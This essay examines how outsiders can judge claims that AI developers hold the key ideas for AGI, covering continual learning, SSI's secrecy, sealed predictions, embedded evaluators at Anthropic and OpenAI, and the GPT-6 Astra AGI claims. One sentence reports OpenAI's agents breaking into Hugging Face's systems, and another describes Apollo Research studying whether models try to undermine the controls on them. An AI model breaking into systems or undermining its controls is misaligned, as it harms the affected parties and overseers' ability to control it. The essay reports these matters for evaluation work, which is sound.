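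In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense, based on an old example of Terry Winograd's, in which a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. Levesque hoped that nobody could pass such a test with statistical tricks. By 2019 researchers had taken language models, trained them further on similar sentences, and got them to answer about 90 per cent correctly. Some researchers replied that the models had exploited patterns in the sentences and still lacked common sense. If they were right, the test had never measured common sense very well.

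On-the-spot reasoning is a less clear case. GPT-4 scored zero on it and GPT-5 scored seven, after OpenAI learned to train models to work through a problem at length before answering. Someone who said in 2023 that reasoning needed a new idea could claim to be right, since Khoja and Hiscott count the first reasoning models as a breakthrough. But a large company found the idea fairly quickly and could add it to its existing kind of model.

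Something similar may have happened with adaptation, for which GPT-5 received no points. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the benchmark's games as testing novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation together, and looks for why the two models failed. Astra has since done far better on those games, though perhaps only because of more training.

These examples do not show that scaling will supply everything else, because they stand out only because the abilities arrived. A fair record would list every ability that critics had declared missing, with the date and what eventually supplied it, and would include those still missing, most prominently continual learning.

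### Does continual learning need a new idea?

A person who starts a job learns from each day's work and is better at the job a month later. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model can learn from what is in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, but it loses what it learned there when a new session begins unless other software saves it. Developers could keep training the model on its new experiences, but neural networks trained this way often lose some of what they learned before.

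Researchers listed this ability as a requirement before language models appeared. Newell's list included learning, and Adams and colleagues specifically required learning that is incremental and happens while the system is operating. The gap has lasted through several generations of models that improved at almost everything else, which is some evidence that closing it needs more than scale.

The score of zero for long-term memory shows that something is missing but not how hard it will be to find, and people who accept the score draw very different conclusions from it. Khoja and Hiscott think one moderate breakthrough may be enough, and quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that many ideas close to existing ones might work. The essay *Continual Learning* argues that the same gap makes the arrival of AGI impossible to predict.

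Memory is also probably not at zero. *AMemGym* (2026), a test of memory in long conversations, gave five models from 2025 memory scores between 0.15 and 0.33 out of 1. These scores are poor, but a system that remembers a little may need a different remedy from one that remembers nothing.

Much of the dispute is about whether saved notes count as learning. Many of the memory tasks that Hendrycks and colleagues propose are simple, such as recalling a grocery list or summarising the end of a novel the user showed the system yesterday. A model with searchable notes could do these without changing its parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that long contexts need too much computation and become too unwieldy for work that lasts weeks. But their definition depends on whether a system can do the tasks, so a model whose notes worked well enough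 would earn all ten points.

An outsider could settle part of this by testing a skill that is hard to write down. For example, a system could spend a month correcting documents for an editor with unusual taste, who marks its mistakes each day. If by the last week it makes far fewer mistakes on new documents and hasn't become worse at other work, it has learned something useful. It matters less whether the learning is in its notes or its parameters, unless the notes stop helping as they accumulate.

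Learning from little data is another disputed gap, and neither of the recent lists of ten includes it as a separate item. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, began by learning from 971,000 games played by people. At ten minutes a game, that is more than 18 years of continuous play, far more than a person needs to become good. Language models are also trained on vastly more text than any person reads in a lifetime.

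But once trained, a model can learn some new tasks quickly, as Astra did with the ARC-AGI-3 games. Whether models need more examples than people therefore depends partly on whether the examples used in training count. A newborn also starts with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, so the fairest comparison may be between an adult and a trained model learning the same new job. If the model needs thousands of examples where the adult needs ten, something is missing, even if the model did well on the games.

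### Requirements that nobody has listed

Nobody can list requirements that nobody has thought of, but it is sometimes possible to estimate how many there are. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose two groups independently list ten requirements each, and five are on both lists. The first group found half of the second group's items, so its ten are probably about half of all the requirements, and there are about 20 in total. The two lists contain 15 between them, so about five are on neither.

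The real lists are not independent, because they all draw heavily on research into the human mind. Any requirement that psychologists overlooked will probably be missing from every list, which would make the estimate too low. Psychologists may have overlooked some abilities because everyone they tested had them. For example, intelligence tests for adults have no section on staying interested in the same goal for a week, but a machine might fail at that.

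Lists based on people can also be too long. Burnell and Kelly think that some aspects of human thinking may not matter for machines, and that machines are likely to have processes that people lack. A project could therefore lack several items on such a list and still have what it needs.

One commentator on the Newell Test pointed out that the test would need a complete list of human characteristics to replace the Turing Test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The Turing Test doesn't need such a list because the examiners can ask about anything. Testing a system on a wide range of ordinary jobs has the same advantage, and Burnell and Kelly say that cognitive tests are no substitute for testing a system on the work it will actually do. If a system gets full marks on every list but keeps failing at such jobs, researchers can look for the cause and add it to the list.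 By then, anyone who used the old list to estimate the remaining work will have underestimated it.

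## How should an outsider weigh a claim that cannot yet be tested?

Many AGI projects are secret or unfinished, so outsiders can't check them against a list of abilities, let alone retrain them without their main idea. A prominent example is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024. Sutskever helped build the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest and later became OpenAI's chief scientist. The company says on its website that its one goal and one product is "a safe superintelligence". Superintelligence means an AI that surpasses people across a broad range of tasks.

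SSI has raised $8 billion from investors, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, which cites The Economist for the total and says that $5 billion came from the chipmaker Nvidia. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the total at $7 billion. In late July 2026 the company was valued at about $32 billion. It had no product and had given no public demonstration in its two years, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026).

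SSI has disclosed very little about its ideas. Sutskever told associates he had found a "different mountain to climb" that showed early signs of promise, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. The company then had about 20 employees, and job candidates had to put their phones in a cage that blocks radio signals before entering the office. In July 2026 Sutskever said SSI was working on overlooked aspects of how the human brain works, as reported in The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. He also said the company now had research worth scaling up.

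A month later, Gilad (2026) wrote in *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* that SSI was approaching the launch of a product meant to overcome the memory limits of existing models and let them adapt to each user in real time. If that is right, SSI is working on the longest-standing gap on the lists of missing abilities. But the article describes only an aim, which many other teams share. A launch would also depart from SSI's earlier stated plan to release nothing until it had built superintelligence.

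Sutskever's public statements amount to a claim that SSI has a promising idea. He has not said in them that it has most of an architecture, so a critic shouldn't hold him to that. SSI's secrecy is almost no evidence either way, because teams hide good ideas from competitors and may hide bad ones too.

### Signals that are hard to fake

A signal is more useful the harder it would be for a team without the key ideas to produce it. By that standard, the signals from most to least useful are dated predictions registered in advance, milestones with stated conditions for failure, the team's forecasting record, confidential review by qualified rivals, researchers' moves between teams, and money raised. This order is a judgement, and a very good review could easily be more useful than an uninformative prediction.

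A secret project can register a prediction without revealing it. The team writes down the expected result, the test and the date, adds some random characters, and runs the document through a hash function, a program that turns any text into a short string. The team then publishes the string. Changing one comma would produce a different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the text. When the date comes, the team publishes the document, and anyone can run it through the same function and check that it produces the published string.

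Registering sealed predictions only works if the team has to open every document it registers. Otherwise it could register many unlikely predictions and reveal only the lucky ones, much as a developer can report only its best variant. The team also has to predict something that people using standard methods would not expect. Nearly every AI company could correctly predict that next year's model will score higher than this year's.

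Milestones are a little easier to reach without the ideas, because a team can often get there by adding engineers and special-purpose code. They become much more informative if the team says beforehand what it would conclude from a failure. For example, SSI could say that its memory mechanism doesn't work if, after a year of training at the new scale, its system still repeats mistakes a user corrected a month earlier. In 1973, Minsky and Papert set a time limit for their demonstrations but did not say which of their beliefs they would give up if they missed it. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports SSI's clearest dated target, which is to have ten times as much computing power within 12 months. Anyone with enough money can meet that target, so meeting it won't show whether the research is working.

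Sutskever's unusually good record of choosing approaches should count for something. He backed deep neural networks before most of the field did, and he was at OpenAI when it bet on scaling. But people who made the same two bets now disagree about what to do next, and many of them still expect more from scaling than he does. His record also consists of choices without stated probabilities, so nobody can tell how confident he was or how many smaller bets he lost. A team could build a better record fairly quickly by forecasting the result of each of its experiments and having an outsider score the forecasts. Even so, a good record would be stronger evidence that the team understands its present system than that it knows how to finish it.

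Nvidia invested in SSI only after getting "rare access" to its research, according to the announcement that Exame describes. Nvidia employs plenty of people who could judge such work, and they presumably did not find it ridiculous. However, Nvidia sells the chips on which SSI will train its systems, so it can benefit even if the research fails. It has also invested in OpenAI, so it need not think that SSI has the better idea. The public doesn't know who looked at the research, for how long, or what doubts they had.

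Rivals who own no shares in the company would make better reviewers. A funder could choose three researchers who work on competing approaches, have them sign confidentiality agreements, and publish only the probability each gives to the claim. Their praise would be more credible because they have a motive to be harsh. But they would also have a motive to steal the idea, so few founders would agree to this.

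Outsiders can learn something from researchers' moves because the people moving may have seen the work. Someone who joins a secretive company usually knows little about its research beforehand, so joining is mostly evidence of the founder's reputation. Leaving is more informative. Daniel Gross, who co-founded SSI and was its first chief executive, left for Meta in 2025. His departure is a mildly bad sign, but Meta was offering people in AI enormous sums at the time, and he was better known as an investor than as a researcher. It would be a much worse sign if several of the people running the main experiments left within a few months for ordinary jobs.

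Funding is the easiest signal for a project to produce without having the key ideas. According to figures Singh cites, 29 new research laboratories raised $23 billion over two years, and fewer than 35 per cent of them had released anything commercial. Hanson noted about his imaginary company UberTool that a large enough return can justify a bet on a tiny chance of success. All of SSI's investors could therefore expect it to fail and still be acting sensibly.

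### Heilmeier's questions

George Heilmeier directed DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, from 1975 to 1977, soon after it received Minsky and Papert's proposal. He wrote a set of questions for anyone asking the agency for money, and DARPA still uses them. They are useful for judging AGI projects because a team can answer most of them without revealing how its system works.

| Heilmeier's question | A useful answer from an AGI project | What SSI has said publicly |
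|---|---|---|
| What are you trying to do? (No jargon.) | A list of jobs the finished system will do | Build a safe superintelligence |
| How is it done today, and what are the limits? | Tests that the best current models fail | More data and chips are no longer enough without new ideas |
| What is new, and why will it succeed? | A mechanism, and a result that a standard model of the same size can't match | It draws on overlooked aspects of the brain |
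| Who cares? | Much the same for every AGI project | Much the same as its rivals |
| What are the risks? | The part most likely to fail, and the dangers if it works | Safety has to stay ahead of capability |
| How much will it cost? | The cost of reaching the next test | No total, though it has raised $7 to 8 billion |
| How long will it take? | Dates with probabilities | Ten times the computing power within a year |
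| What are the midterm and final exams? | Hidden tasks set by outsiders, with pass marks fixed beforehand | Nothing |

The third and last questions are the most useful for judging such a claim. A team without the key ideas can, and usually does, write a stirring answer to "Who cares?" It will have more trouble naming a test that it expects to pass, that its competitors would fail, and that someone else will grade.

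An honest "we don't know" is an acceptable answer to some of these questions. Otherwise they would suit engineering better than research, and a strict funder would turn away someone with a really new idea who may not know how long it will take or what the intermediate steps are. The small group that backed neural networks in 2006 could not have said when their method would succeed, but they could have given a good answer to the last question by proposing to compare error rates in speech and image recognition. Those comparisons later proved them right.

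### Can outsiders judge an idea early?

Reviewers can ask all the right questions and still be unable to tell a good idea from a bad one. The best evidence that they can tell the difference comes from a much less ambitious field than AGI, the assessment of independent inventors' ideas. The Inventor's Assistance Program in Canada has offered these assessments for a modest fee. An analyst rates each idea on 37 criteria, such as technical feasibility, production cost and whether people need it, and then sums up the ratings in a grade from A to E. A grade of D or E means the analyst advises the inventor to stop.

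In *The Return to Independent Invention*, Åstebro (2003) followed 1,091 of these inventions and found that 75, or about 7 per cent, had reached the market. Most of the 75 lost money, but six earned returns above 1,400 per cent. Kahneman (2011) reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that, in the same research, only five of 411 inventions with the lowest grade reached the market, and none of the five succeeded.

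Assuming those 411 are part of the larger sample, five of the 75 inventions that reached the market (6.7 per cent) had received the lowest grade, compared with 406 of the 1,016 that didn't (40 per cent). The lowest grade had a likelihood ratio of 0.067 / 0.40, or about 1 to 6, and lowered the chance of reaching the market from 6.9 per cent to 1.2 per cent. A grade above the lowest had a ratio of only about 1.6, and raised the chance to 10.3 per cent. The analysts were therefore much better at recognising hopeless ideas than promising ones, although the top grades alone may have been more informative.

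Åstebro and Elhedhli (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Simple Decision Heuristics*, examined how the analysts combined their 37 ratings. A simple model that counts an idea's good and bad features separately reproduced most of the analysts' forecasts. On later ideas not used to build the model, it predicted 86 per cent of outcomes correctly. That is less impressive than it sounds because, as with Dreyfus, someone who always predicted failure would also have scored well, with about 93 per cent correct in a sample like the larger one. Ideas with better grades did do better, however, and that matters more than the overall score.

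Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process That Predicts the Commercial Success of New Product Ideas*, studied analysts' forecasts for 559 ideas. The analysts ranked the ideas well, but their forecasts did not match the real chances of success. Their systematic mistake was to concentrate on what distinguished one idea from another and neglect how rarely any idea succeeds. People who review AGI projects are likely to do the same, so it is safer to ask them which of several projects is best and use the base rate to estimate how likely such projects are to succeed in general.

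Kahneman reports that 47 per cent of the inventors whose grade clearly predicted failure carried on anyway, and that on average they doubled their losses before giving up. The others stopped, so the bad grades may have been accurate partly because they led people to quit, but that can't be the whole explanation. If 47 per cent of the 411 inventors carried on, at most five of those roughly 193 people (2.6 per cent) reached the market, which is still only a quarter of the rate for inventions with higher grades.

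These analysts assessed products for familiar markets and had seen a very large number of earlier ideas. AGI reviewers have a harder job because nobody has seen a finished AGI. They can recognise a design that resembles several failed ones, but may reject the rare design that works for a reason nobody has thought of. The Canadian results suggest that reviewers deserve more trust when they find a specific fatal flaw than when they are enthusiastic, and that a founder's decision to carry on after a bad review is weak evidence that the review was wrong.

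### Evaluators inside the companies

Reviewers also need to see the work. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. These evaluators study safety, and nobody has asked them whether either company has the ideas needed for AGI. But the arrangements show how much access a secretive developer will give outsiders.

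On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work under Anthropic's scheme. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need approval to publish.

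The same report says that customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. A shorter report, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, describes these as subjects Anthropic may redact and, for architecture, mentions only "certain model architecture details". The difference matters a great deal for judging ideas, because METR can't assess an architecture it can't see. If it can see the architecture but not write about it, it could at least give a verdict, which others would have to take on trust.

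METR had already produced a report of the second kind in a separate project. From mid-August to late October, it reviewed internal data and interviewed staff to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, including an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It could also list the kinds of important evidence it had to leave out.

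In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup would give competitors a roadmap. That argument is reasonable, and any team with a valuable idea could make it. Because readers can't judge most of METR's evidence, they have to judge its reliability instead. It helps that METR accepts no payment for such work, although the companies give it free access to their models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports that METR's staff disagreed about parts of the assessment.

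OpenAI moved more slowly, and on 16 November its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they may see source code, training data, technical documents and copies of models saved during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. As described, this access includes more of what an outsider would need to judge a design than the METR team gets at Anthropic.

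In practice the access is narrow. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. They can't publish what they learn from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Transluce planned an unpaid six-week assessment starting in early December. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls the access "not comparable" to an employee's and says Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally.

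Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose credible partners but has not kept Altman's promise. Judging by the published terms, he seems right.

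SSI's investors could ask for a similar review. Evaluators with no stake in the company would see the architecture, publish a short verdict, and state what they weren't allowed to see or report. The investors should choose the evaluators, rather than let the company choose its own as Anthropic and OpenAI did.

### A worked example

An outsider can combine such evidence using Bayes' rule. For example, a team might say it has most of the architecture for AGI. The starting probability here is 2 per cent, towards the low end of the range that the record of earlier claims suggests. All the other figures are invented.

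1. The developers say that they are confident. Suppose 90 per cent of teams with sound claims would say so, and 60 per cent of teams with mistaken ones. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. Odds of 1 to 49 become 1.5 to 49, and the probability rises to 3 per cent.
2. The system succeeds on hidden tasks set by outsiders. If 50 per cent of sound projects and 10 per cent of unsound ones would manage this, the ratio is 5. The odds become 7.5 to 49, and the probability rises to 13 per cent.
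3. Somebody removes the claimed idea, retrains the system, and finds that it does much worse. If 60 per cent of sound projects and 20 per cent of unsound ones would get this result, the ratio is 3. The odds become 22.5 to 49, or 31 per cent.

The third step may count the same evidence twice. The team has already passed the hidden tasks, so the right comparison is between sound and unsound projects that have also passed them. An unsound project that passed probably contains some useful idea, and removing it will lower the project's score. If 60 per cent of the sound projects in that group and 40 per cent of the unsound ones would get a supporting ablation result, the ratio is only 1.5, and the final probability is 19 per cent. An ablation on a very different set of tasks would repeat less of the earlier evidence, so its ratio should be closer to 3.

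The result also depends heavily on where the outsider starts:

| Starting probability | After the developers' claim | After the hidden tasks | After the ablation | If the ablation mostly repeats earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 3% | 13% | 31% | 19% |
| 5% | 7% | 28% | 54% | 37% |
| 10% | 14% | 45% | 71% | 56% |

Two people who agree about every piece of evidence can therefore end up at 19 and 71 per cent because they started at 1 and 10 per cent. More evidence would bring them together only slowly. Another independent result with a likelihood ratio of 5 would move them to 53 and 93 per cent. When people disagree about an AGI project, it helps to ask for their starting figures before arguing about the latest demonstration.

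SSI has not got beyond the first of these steps. Suppose it did claim to have most of the architecture. Its own confidence would raise the probability from 2 to 3 per cent, and an outsider who gave Nvidia's review a ratio of 2 would reach about 6 per cent. With the same invented figures, passing a hidden test would raise that to about 23 per cent, and failing one would lower it to about 3 per cent.

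## Has any developer shown that it has the key ideas?

OpenAI is easier to judge than Safe Superintelligence because outsiders can use and test its models. Its leaders have also claimed much more. Between January 2025 and September 2026, they went from saying they knew how to build AGI to suggesting they had built it.

### From "we know how" to "we're there"

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that he and his colleagues were sure they knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He didn't say which definition he meant, and OpenAI had used two. Its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as Kahn (2026) notes in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* VentureBeat's (2025) report on Altman's post gives the other, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The difference matters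 because a machine could meet the charter's definition by doing most paid work better than people and still be bad at other tasks.

Two weeks later, amid rumours that OpenAI had already reached AGI, Altman said that it had not and told people to cut their expectations "100x", according to Fortune (2025). So he was claiming that OpenAI had the ideas for AGI but still had to build it.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in the spring of 2026. In an interview with Kantrowitz, published as *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said that OpenAI had "definitively answered" the question of how far text models could go: "it is going to go to AGI". Asked whether AGI had already arrived, he said, "I'd say I'm basically like 70-80% there." By his definition, AGI would be uneven in ability but could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

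It is hard to tell what the 70 to 80 per cent measures. Brockman also told Kantrowitz that recent models had gone from doing about 20 per cent of a user's tasks to about 80 per cent, so he may have meant the share of tasks, or he may have meant how close he was to being convinced. Neither is a measure of how many of the key ideas OpenAI has. The last fifth of the tasks, for example, could need no new ideas or several. He was more careful elsewhere in the interview. When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text models, he answered "absolutely, yes", and he said the path ahead included "further science and research" as well as engineering.

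OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, Brockman said "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Forlini, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, 2026). He left people to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified, but added, "I think we're there" (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). He had been less definite before the launch, when he told Stratechery that he expected most people's threshold for AGI to fall somewhere among three models: "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model" (*An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*).

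This was Brockman's opinion rather than a formal declaration by the company. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was making one, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). OpenAI's official launch posts gave benchmark scores and did not use the term. Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

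Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, was less hesitant, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and crediting Astra. He had said much the same in March, before Astra existed, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked how long it would take for an AI to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang replied, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." He added that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable.

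| Speaker and date | Words | Definition given | What the speaker claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2025 | "we know how to build AGI" | "As we have traditionally understood it" | The ideas are in hand |
| Huang, March 2026 | "I think we've achieved AGI" | Can build a company worth $1 billion, perhaps briefly | AGI exists |
| Brockman, spring 2026 | "basically like 70-80% there" | Can do almost any intellectual task on a computer | AGI is close, and text models will reach it |
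| Brockman, September 2026 | "I think we're there" | None in the quoted remarks | AGI exists, in his opinion |
| Huang, September 2026 | "AGI has arrived" | None | AGI exists |

Sources disagree about the fourth row. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman was using the definition "generally smarter than humans". But the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, found that neither he nor Huang had specified a definition.

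### Has OpenAI built AGI?

Brockman's definition from the spring is the easiest of these to test, because several benchmarks consist of work on a computer. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary software and gives partial credit, and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, which covers professional work. Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks with many steps. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7, 53.6 and 18.1 per cent on the same three tests.

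Those are real improvements, but a system that could do almost any computer task should score higher than 41 per cent. The tests may contain faulty tasks, as FrontierMath did, or tasks that most office workers would also fail, so a human score under the same conditions would help in interpreting the result. Without one, OpenAI's own figures are evidence against Brockman's claim that "we're there", by the standard he had set a few months earlier.

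The charter's definition is harder to test, because no benchmark covers most economically valuable work. GDPval-AA v2 samples tasks from 44 occupations, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra ranked lower on it among current models than Sol had. On a broader index from the same testing firm, Artificial Analysis, OpenAI lists Astra at 61.2, Sol at 60.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. An average can hide a large gain in one ability, and Astra did improve enormously at learning unfamiliar games, but its 0.3-point gain over Sol on the index is little evidence that it passed a threshold for general ability.

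Huang's March definition of AGI requires a kind of company that doesn't exist yet. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) quotes the analyst Gil Luria, who calls the idea "a hypothetical" until one person with an AI model, or an AI agent alone, builds a billion-dollar business. Huang himself told Fridman that the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia was zero.

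Huang's September statement is very weak evidence. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026, and Huang also promised in his post that another 400,000 Nvidia chips would come online next, as The Next Web points out. He would have had much the same reasons to praise Astra if it had fallen well short of AGI.

### What outsiders made of it

The testers whose results made the strongest case for Astra did not accept the conclusion. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that the evidence was not there yet, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's announcement quoted Greg Burnham of Epoch AI: "The story is: end of one era, start of another." The quote appeared in a section on science and mathematics, just after Astra had nearly completed Epoch AI's hardest set of problems. Burnham was praising a tool for mathematicians and did not mention AGI in the quote, so it does not show that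 he agreed with Brockman.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. Anyone with access to Astra can try to confirm this prediction. A single such failure would refute a claim that Astra can do everything people can, but not a claim based on the charter, which requires only the ability to do most valuable work.

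The most systematic response was the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published a week after the launch. It compares Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over several decades, including Turing's imitation game, making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, attending university as a robot student, and doing ordinary jobs. The society concluded that no test for AGI is generally accepted, and that nobody had tested Astra on several of the abilities such tests cover.

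The society also warned against adding together the achievements of different systems. OpenAI had just announced a proposed proof of a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, but a stronger internal model had produced the proof, and OpenAI had used Astra only to put it into a form that a computer could check. The society didn't fully follow its own warning, because it relied on evidence about earlier GPT models for the imitation game and one other test. That is fairly reasonable for a conversation test, since a newer model is unlikely to have become much worse at conversation. The society also isn't neutral, because Ben Goertzel, who has a rival design, helped to set it up.

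Gary Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and pointed to a list of ten tasks that he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. The tasks are:

- follow a new film, including when to laugh
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write accurate short biographies
- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write legal briefs without inventing cases
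- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar
- make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize
- turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Marcus and Brundage would count success on at least eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence of generality. Three of the tasks call for prize-winning work, so someone who could do only the other seven would fail. Roytburg presents the list as a way of making "a well-educated adult" tangible, but very few well-educated adults could pass it. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes a similar objection, and accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had also helped to write the 2025 definition based on ten mental abilities. The accusation is only partly fair. Marcus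 did choose the harder of his two standards, but he did not invent the list to exclude Astra, since he and Brundage published it at the end of 2024 as part of a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027.

Astra has arguably made some progress on at least two of the tasks, learning games and formalising proofs. Passing the whole list would be very strong evidence that Astra is AGI by an ordinary definition, but failing it would not show that it isn't.

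Investors are another source of outside opinion. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that if investors expected AI to raise economic growth by several percentage points, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise by about as much. Real rates hardly moved in response to Astra's release. This is evidence against an imminent economic explosion, but investors could think that Astra is as capable as a person and still expect companies to take many years to use it well.

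The evidence doesn't support the claim that OpenAI has built AGI. Astra falls short of Brockman's spring definition by OpenAI's own figures, and nobody has shown that it meets the charter's definition. "Generally smarter than humans" is too vague to confirm or refute.

### The panel that was to decide

For a while, OpenAI could not have formally made this claim without an outside check. When Microsoft first invested in the company in 2019, their agreement gave Microsoft commercial rights to OpenAI's technology up to, but not including, AGI. OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. Kahn recounts that, as The Information reported, a 2023 version of the agreement defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI reportedly had revenues of $13 billion in 2025 and still used up $8 billion in cash.

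These terms gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to resist. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. Quite a lot depended on the panel's decision:

- OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, according to Microsoft (2025).
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would also last until AGI.
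- Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first, in terms that Willison (2026) quotes.

The panel could have been a good model for judging developers' claims, but The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* criticized the companies for not saying who would sit on it, what criteria it would use or how it would define AGI. If the definition had stayed secret, the panel might have settled the contract question without telling the public much.

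On 27 February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged. New terms in April removed most of the reasons for having them. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total, and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud provider.

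The April licence term covers only models and products, so it is less clear what happened to the confidential research methods. But when Brockman launched Astra, he said AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. If the panel still formally exists, it has little or nothing to decide, and OpenAI doesn't need its approval to talk about an AGI era.

The change removed both a motive for falsely claiming AGI and a check on such claims. Before April, declaring AGI could have saved OpenAI a great deal of money, but experts would have had to agree. By September, a declaration would have changed nothing between the two companies. Brockman therefore risked little by making his remark, and an outsider should give it less weight than a formal declaration that a panel had examined.

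### Does OpenAI need only more work?

Even if OpenAI has not built AGI, it could have all the ideas it needs to do so, as Altman claimed in January 2025. There is better evidence for this claim. OpenAI's models have kept improving for years and have gained abilities that critics said they lacked, including reasoning at length and learning the rules of unfamiliar games. Astra has also helped produce new mathematics. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are no more than 240 apart, and OpenAI reduced that number to 186 with Astra's help. OpenAI published the proof, so other mathematicians can check it.

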